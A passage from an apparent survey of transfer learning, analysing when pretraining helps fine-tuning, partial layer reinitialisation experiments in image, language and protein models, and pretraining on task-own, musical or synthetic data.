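Hernandez and colleagues take a small exponent as a sign that the pretraining data resembles the task, but Li and colleagues found the largest exponents on the most similar tasks, so the exponent is evidently not a dependable measure of similarity. The two studies also conflict on model size. Li and colleagues found a negative exponent for model size on every task, meaning that smaller models saved relatively more data, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models benefited more on Python. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data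 Composition* (2026) also found that larger models benefited more from pretraining, in 300 fine-tuning runs on particle jets across 12 model sizes.

The multiplier can rise with task data, at least in theory. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes conditions under which transfer in a simple linear model makes the error start lower and fall at a faster rate. Suppose the error with n examples is 1/n^0.5 from random initialisation and 1/n^0.75 after pretraining. With 100 examples, the pretrained model does as well as a randomly initialised model with 1,000. With 10,000 examples, it does as well as one with a million. The multiplier rises from 10 to 100, even though the gap in error between the two models at the same number of examples shrinks from 0.068 to 0.009.

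### Ten EEG models that gain more from more data

The clearest conflict with the usual finding comes from *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It introduced EEG-Arena, a benchmark for networks that read brain activity, with 57 tasks such as detecting seizures, identifying sleep stages and telling which hand a person is imagining moving. For each of ten pretrained models, Chen, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and also trained the same architecture from random weights. They did both with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data, keeping the validation and test sets the same.

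The mean gain from pretraining rose from 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the task data to 8.2 with all of it. With 25% of the data or more, each of the ten models gained on average. Pretraining therefore helped little when task data was scarcest, which is where it is usually found to help most.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pretrained models can beat supervised ones when labels are limited, because eight of the ten were already ahead after the first pass through the training data. That pass covered every labelled recording in the full dataset, so the early lead shows a benefit when training is short, not when labels are few. The relevant evidence is the gain at 2%, which is close to zero at 0.4 points.

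### Possible reasons for the conflict

Part of the conflict may come from measuring the gain in percentage points. The invented scores below are for a task with two equally common labels, where guessing gives 50% and no network can do better than 90%. In this example, pretraining raises the score exactly as much as having ten times as much labelled data would, at every dataset size.

| Labelled examples | Random start | Pretrained start | Gain in points |
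|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 88% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 88% | 90% | 2 |

The gain rises and then falls, although the multiplier never changes. Pretraining would therefore seem to help more as data increases if a study tested only the first three sizes, and less if it tested only the last three. The three radar tasks with a peak fit this pattern, and the EEG tasks could all be on the rising side. Brain recordings are noisy, so a network may need many of them before it does much better than guessing, whether it starts from pretrained or random weights.

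Ceilings do occur. *What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?* (2024), which studied language models fine-tuned on other kinds of data, found that every model scored the same on a satellite-image task, with or without pretraining. For the EEG result, the important question is whether at 2% both networks are close to guessing, which the average gain can't show. Calculating the multiplier for each task would help separate the explanations. If it stays level, the rising gain comes from the scoring scale, and if it rises, pretraining is helping the networks make better use of additional labels.

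Chen and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They think the pretrained features are general and that a network needs enough labelled data to align them with a particular task. This is plausible, since full fine-tuning on a few recordings could also distort good features. Kokate and colleagues explained the losses in some of their EEG networks this way. If this happens at 2%, a linear probe on the pretrained network should beat full fine-tuning there and lose its lead as the data grows. But a network can sometimes use its pretrained features with few labels. In the flood-mapping result, 30 examples were enough for a large gain, at least with learning rates that protect the early layers.

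Another experiment in the benchmark bears indirectly on this explanation. Chen and colleagues pretrained one architecture, REVE-base, on between 600 and 30,000 hours of recordings and measured what fine-tuning changed. With more pretraining data, fine-tuning changed the weights less relative to their original size, but changed the network's outputs more. The changes also spread from the last layers into the middle ones, while the early layers stayed fairly stable. The average score also rose, by 6.7 points when the test used people whose other recordings were in the training data and by 4.2 points when it used new people.

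Chen and colleagues take this to mean that well-pretrained features are easy to reorganise with small adjustments. That would fit their explanation but doesn't test it, because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining data, not the number of labels. The measure of weight movement can also mislead, because it divides the distance moved by the size of the pretrained weights. If longer pretraining makes the weights larger, the measure falls even when the weights move just as far.

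Training of the randomly initialised networks may also have stopped too early, as it did for He and colleagues' detectors at the usual training length. Chen and colleagues applied a common optimisation procedure and don't describe a longer schedule or a separate learning-rate search for the scratch models, so part of the 8.2-point gain could disappear with longer training. But undertraining doesn't easily explain why the gain rises with more data. If every run makes the same number of passes through its data, a scratch network gets 50 times as many gradient steps on the full dataset as on the 2% sample, which should help it catch up. Undertraining could still produce a rising gain if neither network has time to learn anything at 2% and only the pretrained one does at 100%. Longer runs on both the 2% sample and the full dataset would show whether undertraining explains the trend.

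Averaging could hide any of these patterns. Two per cent of a large sleep dataset may be thousands of recordings, while 2% of a small study of imagined movement may be a handful, yet both count towards the same point on the curve. If the gain on each task peaks at a different number of labels, the average can rise even though pretraining has begun to matter less on some tasks. The ten models agree from 25% upwards, so one unusual network can't be the cause, but a few influential tasks could be, because each model's gain is an average over tasks. Plotting each task separately against its number of labelled recordings, instead of a percentage, would show whether the EEG results contradict the others.

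## Replacing some of the pretrained weights

Most of the comparisons so far used either all of a network's pretrained weights or none. In partial reinitialisation, researchers keep some pretrained layers, give the others random weights, fine-tune the whole network and compare its score with that of the intact model. The drop in score measures how much the replaced weights contributed on that task, given the weights that stayed.

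Partial reinitialisation keeps the architecture and the number of trainable weights the same, so the networks being compared differ only in their starting values. Freezing or deleting layers can also test what they contribute, but frozen layers can't adapt, so a frozen network may do badly even if its pretrained weights are useful, and deleting layers makes the network smaller.

### Copied layers in an image network

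The method goes back to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014). They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, added randomly initialised layers on top and trained the result on B. They repeated this for each number of copied layers from one to seven, once with the copied layers frozen and once with all layers trained.

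As a control, they also copied layers from the B network and retrained on B. With one or two frozen layers, the network matched its original accuracy of 62.5%. It did worse with three to six, especially with four or five. The copied features must have been suitable, since the same layers had already supported 62.5% on the same task. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way that new upper layers couldn't relearn alone. They called this fragile co-adaptation. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the copied layers were trained too.

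A low score from frozen layers with new layers on top can therefore occur because the features don't suit the new task or because the split separated layers that depended on each other. When the frozen layers were copied from A, separating dependent layers caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, and features too specific to A caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

When all layers were trained, networks with layers from A did better on B than networks trained only on B. The gain averaged 1.6 points, or 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because control networks trained for as long scored 1.4 and 1.7 points lower, respectively. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs per layer. The averages are therefore more reliable than the differences between single layers.

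### BERT with its upper layers reset

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* applied the method to BERT and varied the amount of task data. For each k from 0 to 12, Tamkin and colleagues kept BERT's first k layers, reset the layers above them and fine-tuned the whole network. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). They used 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training examples, except on CoLA, which has only 8,500. They never reset the word embeddings, so even the k = 0 network kept some pretrained weights.

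When data was plentiful, the early layers provided most of the gain, apparently because the network could learn its own replacements for the middle and later layers. With 500 examples, keeping only the early layers could bring almost no benefit, probably because there was too little data to rebuild the layers after them. The 500-example runs on SST-2 were an exception. A claim such as "BERT's grammar is in layer 5" is therefore of little use for understanding fine-tuning unless it comes with a dataset size.

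The comparison could have been unfair to the reset layers, since every network trained at a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits pretrained weights. Tamkin and colleagues tried a rate five times higher for the reset layers, which made the scores more variable but no better. They also trained some networks for up to ten passes through the data. Training beyond three passes made little difference with 5,000 examples but raised scores by several points with 500, so they used five passes for the smaller set. These checks make undertraining a less likely explanation than in many of the earlier comparisons, though they tried only one alternative learning rate.

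### Useful layers that probes miss

Linear probes on BERT's first six layers scored near chance, but keeping those layers and resetting the other six still gave large gains after fine-tuning when data was plentiful. Using the probes to decide which layers to keep would have meant discarding the most valuable ones.

The two methods measure different things. A probe does well only if a weighted sum of the layer's outputs already separates the labels. An early layer whose outputs don't do this can still be useful, because later layers can learn to combine them during fine-tuning, just as one extra layer made the XOR example solvable.

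Probes and resets agreed more closely when there were only 500 examples, so a probe may be a reasonable guide to a layer's value when labels are very scarce, but a poor one otherwise.

### Necessary layers and sufficient layers

Changing k when keeping the first k layers changes both the number of pretrained layers and their position. To separate the two, Tamkin and colleagues took each block of three neighbouring layers and either reset only that block or kept only that block, with 5,000 examples and ten runs each. A block is necessary for a given score if resetting it lowers the score. It is sufficient for some gain if a network that keeps only that block scores higher than one with every layer reset.

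Early blocks were generally more useful than late ones, but the pattern depended on the task. On QNLI, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers. Resetting the middle layers was particularly harmful on SST-2, while on CoLA the effects were spread more evenly.

A layer's pretrained weights can be sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse. Suppose two layers can each detect negation. Resetting either one doesn't hurt performance because the other still detects it, so neither is necessary, although each may be sufficient. Now suppose a later layer turns detected negation into a judgement about the whole review. Resetting that layer hurts performance, but keeping only its pretrained weights doesn't help, because the layers below it no longer detect negation.

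When Tamkin and colleagues reset one layer of BERT at a time, the scores hardly changed, except when they reset the first layer for CoLA. Resetting all twelve layers lowered the scores greatly. Adding up the twelve individual drops would therefore badly underestimate how much the layers contribute together, just as the separate gains from pretraining and fine-tuning were not additive in an earlier section.

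The drops could be small because some layers are redundant, or because BERT can bypass a bad layer. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so a layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone. If the reset f(x) is unhelpful, training can shrink it so that the layer passes x on almost unchanged. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that the random layer learned to do what the pretrained layer did. The bypass is imperfect because BERT applies layer norm after each addition, and resetting a layer also resets its layer norm. However, keeping the pretrained layer norm parameters didn't improve the results.

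In a last experiment, Tamkin and colleagues kept all twelve pretrained layers but shuffled their order. After fine-tuning, these networks scored only slightly higher on average than a network with random layers. Orders that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 over ten shuffles.

Shuffling the layers kept every weight at its pretrained value and left each layer internally intact, so BERT's pretraining can't help mainly by giving the weights a convenient scale. The layers must depend on receiving the right kind of input from the layers below. Shuffling may exaggerate this dependence, though, because a pretrained layer in the wrong place can change its input in strong, systematic ways that training must first undo. The effects of a randomly initialised layer may be easier to overcome.

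### Tables and text in Llama and Gemma

In *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, Fadlon and Bar (2026) used the same method on two newer language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They compared three text tasks with five tabular ones, such as predicting heart disease from a patient's records or predicting whether a bank's client will take out a deposit. They wrote out each table row as text ("Age: 58, Sex: M, Chest Pain Type: ATA") followed by a question.

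On the full tabular datasets, models with every transformer layer reset did about as well as pretrained ones, and sometimes better. On text, the pretrained models kept a large lead. With only 32 tabular examples, both versions did poorly. The gain from pretraining was largest at around 128 to 512 examples and had mostly gone by 1,024. A fixed saving in labelled data can produce this rise and fall when the gain is measured in points.

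When Fadlon and Bar kept the lowest layers and reset the rest, scores on tabular data levelled off after one or two pretrained layers. Scores on text rose gradually with each further layer, though they levelled off earlier on TREC, a question-classification task. Linear probes showed a similar pattern here, with scores nearly flat across layers for tables and rising steadily for text.

Fadlon and Bar kept the pretrained embeddings in every version, so even the randomly initialised one started with pretrained vectors for words such as "metformin" or "cholesterol". They also drew the random weights with the same spread as the pretrained ones, so the baseline already had a suitable scale. The small gain on tabular data therefore measures what the arrangement of the transformer layers' weights added, not the value of pretraining as a whole. The embeddings might have contributed a good deal.

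The tuning favoured the pretrained models, whose reported score is the better of full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The random models had only full fine-tuning. This advantage makes the near-tie on tables more convincing and the pretrained models' lead on text slightly less so. One tabular task, California house prices, may have been too easy to reveal any gain, as the pretrained Llama scored 100%. Fadlon and Bar also excluded settings where the models often gave answers in the wrong format. On SNLI, some points on Gemma's curve come from a single run, and neither model had a valid run with 11 layers, so small steps in the text curves mean little.

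In a further experiment, Fadlon and Bar cut each model down to one pretrained transformer layer and found that it did about as well as the full model. They argue from this that the most useful weights for tables are in the first layer. But the full random model did about as well too, and they don't report a one-layer model with random weights. One layer plus pretrained embeddings may therefore be enough for these tables, whatever the layer's starting weights.

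They also summarise the BERT study's result backwards. In that study, early layers were enough when data was plentiful, and the network relied more on later layers when data was scarce. Their summary is that only a few early layers matter when examples are scarce and that more layers become useful as data grows.

### Scale, simple features or composed features

If pretrained weights help, they might do so for several reasons, and replacing weights in different ways can separate them.

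| What the weights might supply | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A convenient scale | Use random weights with the pretrained mean and spread, or shuffle the weights within each layer | The score matches real pretrained weights |
| Low-level features, such as edge detectors | Keep only the lowest layers | Most of the gain remains |
| Features composed over many layers | Keep more and more layers in their original order | The gain keeps growing with depth |

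More than one can be true of the same network, so the useful question is how much of the gain each test recovers.

Raghu and colleagues ran the scale test on retina pictures, where pretraining had improved the final scores very little. Statistics-only initialisation made ResNet-50 learn much faster than ordinary random weights. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer gave about the same speed, so the exact distribution of values hardly mattered beyond its mean and spread. The effect was weaker in their smaller networks. The final scores for ResNet-50 were:

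| Retina pictures | Random | Statistics only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 pictures, copying the scale recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. The differences in the other rows are too small to split this way.

Raghu and colleagues also kept pretrained weights up to a certain depth and randomised the rest, which they call weight transfusion. Keeping the first layer alone gave the largest single reduction in the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%, even though each later stage added several layers. That layer's filters respond mostly to edges and stripes. The network learned just as fast when the researchers replaced them with striped filters generated from a formula, which suggests that the useful part of the layer can be specified without pretraining.

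Pretraining the first layer saved the most steps but added less to the final score. With 5,000 pictures, a network with only that layer pretrained scored 92.9%, which accounts for only 0.7 of the 2.4 points that full pretraining added. The rest of the gain came from the higher layers, from better scale or from both, and there was no statistics-only run with 5,000 pictures to tell these apart.

The upper half of the network didn't need its pretrained weights. Raghu and colleagues kept the pretrained weights up to the second of ResNet-50's four blocks, halved the number of channels above that and started those layers from random weights. This network learned as fast and scored as well as the fully pretrained one. They also looked for the co-adaptation problem reported in 2014 and didn't find it. With the lower layers frozen, random upper layers did as well as pretrained ones. They suggest that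 the upper layers have to change so much for medical images that they learn to fit the lower layers anyway.

### Five medical datasets and four networks

The retina result raised a broader suspicion that pretraining on photographs helps medical networks mainly through scale. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, using five datasets and four networks of similar size. They searched for learning rates separately and gave the fully random networks a rate three times that of the others. The table shows the two networks that differed most, DeiT-S (a plain image transformer) and ResNet-50. The maximum score is 1, but the measure differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

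| Dataset (pictures) | DeiT, random | DeiT, statistics only | DeiT, pretrained | ResNet, random | ResNet, statistics only | ResNet, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (3,662) | .684 | .721 | .894 | .845 | .848 | .888 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | .907 | .895 | .949 | .919 | .933 | .957 |
| Skin lesions (about 25,000) | .576 | .607 | .824 | .664 | .635 | .795 |
| Chest x-rays (224,316) | .740 | .734 | .792 | .796 | .794 | .800 |
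| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | .921 | .916 | .962 | .948 | .959 | .960 |

Scale explains nearly all of the gain from pretraining in only one of these ten cases, ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue, where it recovered .011 of the .012 gain. In five cases, the statistics-only network scored slightly below the ordinary randomly initialised one. Where pretraining helped a lot, as on skin lesions, nearly all the benefit required the actual arrangement of the weights. The same control had also given mixed results with frozen GPT-2.

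Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier study's finding was a special case that applies to large datasets unlike ImageNet, used with networks that already suit images. ResNet-50 is designed to detect local patterns, whereas a plain transformer has to learn to do so. On the small retina dataset, the two pretrained networks scored almost the same, .894 and .888, but with random initialisation DeiT scored far below ResNet-50. Most of DeiT's larger gain from pretraining therefore came from making up for what its architecture lacked.

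The attention patterns fit this account. Without pretrained layers, DeiT's attention spread across the whole image at every depth, even after fine-tuning. With pretrained layers, the early layers mixed local and global attention. The medical datasets were apparently too small for the network to learn local attention from them alone.

To find which layers' pretrained weights helped, Matsoukas and colleagues kept the pretrained weights up to a given depth and used statistics-only weights above it. DeiT's scores jumped when they kept the first few blocks, then levelled off as they kept more. ResNet-50's scores rose roughly evenly with depth on the small datasets and stayed flat on the large ones. A DeiT cut down to its first five blocks matched the full twelve-block model to within .002 on four datasets. On skin lesions, it scored .812 and the full model scored .824.

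They also reset individual layers of the finished networks to their starting weights, one at a time. In the partly pretrained transformers, this often did the most damage at the boundary between the pretrained and random blocks. Fine-tuning had evidently resolved the mismatch by changing the layers there, which helps explain why it avoids the losses that Yosinski and colleagues saw with frozen layers.

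### Proteins: the explanations side by side

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) tested all these explanations together in 370 experiments on protein language models, which learn to guess hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They froze the models and trained linear probes on the outputs. Their controls were ordinary random weights, pretrained weights shuffled to keep only their scale, and a linear model that received just the amino acids.

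They then asked whether the score kept rising with deeper layers, larger models and longer pretraining. If it did, the task was using complex features. If it stopped rising after a few layers, low-level features were enough. These are some of the scores for ESM-1b, a transformer with 650 million weights:

| Task | Pretrained | Shuffled weights | Random | Amino acids only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape of the protein chain (accuracy) | .82 | .48 | .45 | .49 |
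| Melting temperature (rank correlation) | .58 | .27 | .32 | .12 |
| Viability of altered viruses (rank correlation) | .65 | .38 | .04 | .00 |
| Binding strength, 381 training examples (rank correlation) | .54 | .39 | .55 | .54 |

Each explanation fitted some tasks. On local shape, neither control came near the pretrained model, and the score kept rising with depth, size and pretraining time. This is the study's best evidence for composed features, but it came only from the three versions of this task. Melting temperature and four other tasks also gained from pretraining, but mostly within the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. In the virus task, scale may account for part of the gain, but the random score varied too much between seeds (±.26) to say how much. On the hardest binding task, pretraining didn't help.

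Shuffled weights could also be worse than ordinary random ones. CARP, a convolutional model of similar size, scored .48 on another binding task when pretrained, .38 from random weights and .18 from shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the scale of the trained weights, which evidently doesn't always suit a random network.

These results describe frozen models, and the BERT experiments are a reason not to extend them to fine-tuning. Even if a probe's score levels off at layer 5, the later layers may still be a good starting point for further training. Li and colleagues note that fully fine-tuned models can do better, and in earlier work a fine-tuned ESM-1b reached .67 on melting temperature, compared with .58 for the probe. They also acknowledge that their cut-off for "keeps rising", a rank correlation above 0.9 between layer number and score, was arbitrary.

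### Attention layers and feedforward layers

Researchers can reset one kind of weight throughout the network instead of resetting whole layers. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this with very small transformers pretrained on simple exercises such as copying a sequence or matching brackets. When they fine-tuned a model pretrained on copying to retrieve an item from a long sequence, it scored 18.8% with all its pretrained weights and 99.0% with only the attention weights kept.

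Some pretrained weights were therefore harmful, and resetting them helped. Shinnick and colleagues blame the feedforward layers, which may have learned things specific to copying. But the attention-only network also had new embeddings, which could also explain the improvement. When the task was to add numbers written backwards, keeping only the attention weights worked less well than keeping the feedforward weights or keeping everything.

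They also built a network with attention layers from a model pretrained to remove repeated symbols and feedforward layers from one pretrained on Rule 110, a relative of the Rule 90 procedure described earlier. After fine-tuning, the combined network scored between 80% and 99% on four tasks, while each of the source models did badly on at least one. Scores varied widely between seeds, by up to 17 points for the combined network. The basic networks had only two layers, so it is unclear whether layers from larger models could be separated and recombined as successfully.

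Results for larger transformers differ on which kind of weight matters most. *Breaking the Scale Barrier* (2026) transferred part of the information in a model's weights to a shallower model and initialised the rest at random. For an image transformer on ImageNet, transferring only the feedforward weights gave 54.8% accuracy, almost as much as the 55.3% from transferring everything. For BERT on the GLUE tasks, the attention weights mattered more. Transferring only those gave an average score of 63.61, compared with 58.08 for the feedforward weights and 64.63 for everything. The researchers interpret this as a difference between images and language.

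A difference between the two kinds of data can't be the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that when transformers were pretrained on the task's own inputs, the pretrained attention weights accounted for most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, an image dataset. Starting the feedforward layers from pretrained weights had little or no effect. The two studies used different networks, pretraining and ways of transferring the weights, and any of these differences could have reversed the result.

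On CIFAR-10 too, keeping only the pretrained attention weights didn't recover the full benefit of pretraining. The score came close to that of full pretraining only when the researchers also kept the embeddings and normalisation parameters. They point out that attention weights learn to work on inputs of a particular form. If the other components start at random, the same weights produce different attention patterns, which distort the input to the next layer, and the error can grow from layer to layer. A kept component can therefore score poorly because the others are random, even if it would be valuable in the intact model.

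## Pretraining again on different data

Random initialisation removes everything that pretraining gives a network, including facts from outside the task, general skills such as matching similar items, and weights that are easy to train. Researchers can remove less by pretraining the same architecture again on different data. For example, if they use only the task's own text, the network still learns to predict words but gains no knowledge from elsewhere. Any improvement over random initialisation must then come from something other than outside knowledge.

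Each comparison needs a new pretraining run, which is expensive, so the language models retrained in the studies below have at most 1.3 billion weights. The new data should also differ from the old in only one respect, which is hard to arrange. Replacing Wikipedia with product reviews, for example, changes the subject, the style and usually the amount of text.

### The task's own text

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested ten text classification datasets containing between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text. Their main network was a small ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with 14 million weights that learns to spot words a helper network has filled in wrongly. For each dataset, they pretrained it on the training texts without the labels, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with the labels. They compared this with a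 random start, with the released ELECTRA, whose pretraining used books and Wikipedia, and with an ELECTRA pretrained on a sample of Wikipedia the same size as the dataset. These are the accuracies on seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Text | Random start | Own text | Same amount of Wikipedia | Books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 27 MB | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
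| QQP (same question or not) | 43 MB | 82.9% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow) | 65 MB | 65.5% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 139 MB | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Discovery (linking words) | 293 MB | 17.0% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 461 MB | 61.9% | 65.3% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| Amazon (positive or negative) | 1,427 MB | 93.9% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

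The network pretrained on the task's own text beat the released one on seven of the ten datasets, although the released one was pretrained on roughly 10 to 500 times as much text. With RoBERTa, which has 110 million weights, pretraining on the task's own text did better on five of the ten. A gain over random initialisation is therefore not evidence that a network has transferred knowledge from other text. Pretraining on books and Wikipedia added 7.4 points on QQP, but pretraining on QQP's own text alone could have added just as much.

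The small Wikipedia samples did nearly as well, so the task's own text isn't special either. Most of these tasks required only a modest amount of training in predicting real text.

Some of the random starts had also failed to train. ELECTRA and RoBERTa both scored exactly 50% on PAWS, which has two labels, and RoBERTa scored 31.8% on MNLI, which has three. These scores are about what random guessing would give, so on these datasets much of the gain comes from getting the model to learn at all.

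Another experiment suggests that the small differences in the table mean little. Krishna and colleagues split four datasets at random into halves, pretrained a network on each half, and fine-tuned each network separately on both halves. On QQP, the network pretrained on the first half scored 84.3% and 84.8% after the two fine-tuning runs, and the one pretrained on the second half scored 88.7% and 88.4%. They take this as a sign that the pretraining data matters more than the fine-tuning data. But two random halves of a dataset contain almost the same kind of text, so the four-point gap more likely comes from chance variation between pretraining runs. If so, a half-point lead over the released model could also be due to chance.

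Outside text clearly helped on harder tasks. On SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, ELECTRA scored 15.8 from random weights, 63.0 after pretraining on the task's text and 76.0 after pretraining on books and Wikipedia. On SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, RoBERTa scored 28.0%, 45.2% and 70.4%, so more than half the gain required outside text. These datasets contain at most 30 megabytes, and Krishna and colleagues don't report results for them from pretraining on an equally small sample of Wikipedia, so the extra gain could come from knowledge of the world or simply from more pretraining text.

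Networks with similar scores also made different mistakes. On 14.8% of MNLI examples, either the own-text network or the released one was right, but not both. For two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network, the figure was 6% to 7%. The different pretraining texts may not fully explain this gap, because the own-text and released networks also came from separate pretraining runs, while the two copies shared one.

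### How scratch baselines misranked architectures

Researchers often train new architectures from scratch when they compare them, so that no design benefits from better pretraining data. Amos, Berant and Gupta showed in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) that this can produce the wrong ranking. They used Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, including ListOps and a version of CIFAR-10 in which the model reads images one pixel at a time. Transformers had done badly on it, and S4 had done much better. S4 carries a running summary along the sequence and has starting values designed to preserve distant information.

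Amos and colleagues first pretrained each network on the task's own training inputs, by hiding some tokens and having the network predict them, and then fine-tuned it. The average scores were:

| Network | From scratch | Pretrained on the task's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original benchmark settings | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| Transformer, larger, with newer position encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
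| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

In the published scores, S4 led the transformer by 32 points. Using a larger transformer with a newer way of encoding positions cut the gap to 12 points without pretraining. Pretraining both networks on the task's inputs then cut it to about half a point.

The pretrained networks trained for longer in total, so Amos and colleagues ran a control on two tasks that fixed the total number of passes through the data. Spending a fifth of those passes on pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5% on images read pixel by pixel and from 79.1% to 90.2% on film reviews read letter by letter. S4 gained two points on the reviews and lost slightly on the images. Extra training time therefore can't explain the transformer's improvement.

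Pretraining could also replace careful design. A much simpler relative of S4, started from ordinary random values, averaged 55.0% on four of the tasks when trained from scratch and 80.5% after pretraining on those tasks' inputs. S4, with its special starting values, averaged 82.9% on the same four when trained from scratch.

On single pixels, a three-layer transformer pretrained to predict the next pixel in the training pictures reached 76.0%. Rothermel and colleagues got 67.8% on this task by fine-tuning all of a 12-layer GPT-2. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough, but the small network evidently learned at least as much of use from 50,000 or fewer pictures as GPT-2 did from millions of web pages.

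Pretraining on text still helped. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia 70M and a randomly initialised copy of it. The pretrained model's published average is 5.3 points higher, but it includes a task on which both models scored at chance, while the random copy's average leaves that task out. Over the five tasks that both models could do, the gain from pretraining is 8.9 points. The larger transformer in the table gained 12.7 points on those five tasks from pretraining on the tasks' own inputs.

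### Closer and more distant images

In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) pretrained chest x-ray models on some kinds of data that fall between own-task data and general web data. He pretrained a small image transformer without labels on 100,000 pictures from one of four sources, then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 labelled x-rays from a US hospital. The ImageNet weights in the table below came from ordinary pretraining with labels, and the scores are AUCs.

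| Pretraining pictures | Test x-rays, same hospital | Test x-rays, hospital in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 64.8% | 59.1% |
| Chest CT scans | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Retina scans | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| X-rays from another hospital | 79.7% | 90.5% |
| X-rays from the task's own dataset | 80.2% | 88.8% |

Krones concludes that pretraining improves on ImageNet only when the images closely match those in the task. At the same hospital, however, pretraining on retina scans improved on random initialisation by 12.6 points, compared with 15.4 for the task's own x-rays. Most of the gain there therefore did not depend on pretraining with chest images or x-rays. At the Vietnamese hospital, x-ray pretraining led retina pretraining by more than 10 points, so testing only on familiar data would have hidden most of the benefit of matching the images.

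Krones fine-tuned for only 30 passes through the data, which probably left the randomly initialised network undertrained. The score for pretraining on the same dataset may also be slightly too high. The training and validation sets together contain 86,524 x-rays, so the 100,000 sampled for pretraining must include more than 13,000 test images, though without their labels.

### Music, code and paired symbols

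Experiments can go further by removing natural language from the pretraining data. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) pretrained LSTMs on various kinds of sequence, froze the LSTM layers, retrained only the word vectors on Spanish, and measured the network's perplexity on Spanish text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

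| Pretraining data | Tokens | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 100 million | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 100 million | 493 |
| Piano music | 23 million | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 100 million | 171 |
| Pairs of symbols that can cross | 100 million | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 9.5 million | 139 |
| English | 100 million | 85 |
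| Spanish | 100 million | 52 |

Music shares no words with Spanish, and Papadimitriou and Jurafsky gave every dataset a separate vocabulary, so the network can't have carried over any meanings. They attribute the gain to abstract structure, that is, a learned tendency to relate each item to earlier ones.

The best-controlled comparison is between the random words with Spanish frequencies and the crossing pairs. Both use the same symbol frequencies, but each symbol in the crossing pairs occurs twice, and this cut perplexity from 493 to 170. Nesting the pairs, like brackets inside brackets, gave no further improvement. The crossing pairs weren't entirely free of language, though, because the researchers took the distances between paired symbols from the distances between related words in Spanish sentences.

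The random-word baseline probably exaggerates the gains. Earlier words don't help predict the next one in random text, so an LSTM trained on it may learn to ignore them. That could make it worse at Spanish than an untrained LSTM, which the study doesn't include. The score of 493 therefore reflects pretraining on noise and can't be used as the score for a frozen, randomly initialised network.

*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) attributes the transfer from music to attention weights that track long-range and hierarchical patterns. It compares the return of a musical theme, for instance, to a verb agreeing with its subject. The 2020 results are a reason for caution about the hierarchical part of this explanation, since pretraining on crossing pairs helped the LSTM as much as pretraining on nested ones.

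### Text from random programs

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, went further and generated data with no intended content. He filled a store with strings of random or repeated characters, then had an LSTM with random weights write new strings based on some of them. The new strings went back into the store, where other random LSTMs could process them. The results look like gibberish but contain regularities, and a transformer learned to predict them one character at a time.

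Part of the justification is mathematical. Suppose a generator c has probability p(c) of being drawn, and produces a string x with probability P_c(x). The probability of x over all generators is

m(x) = Σ p(c) P_c(x)

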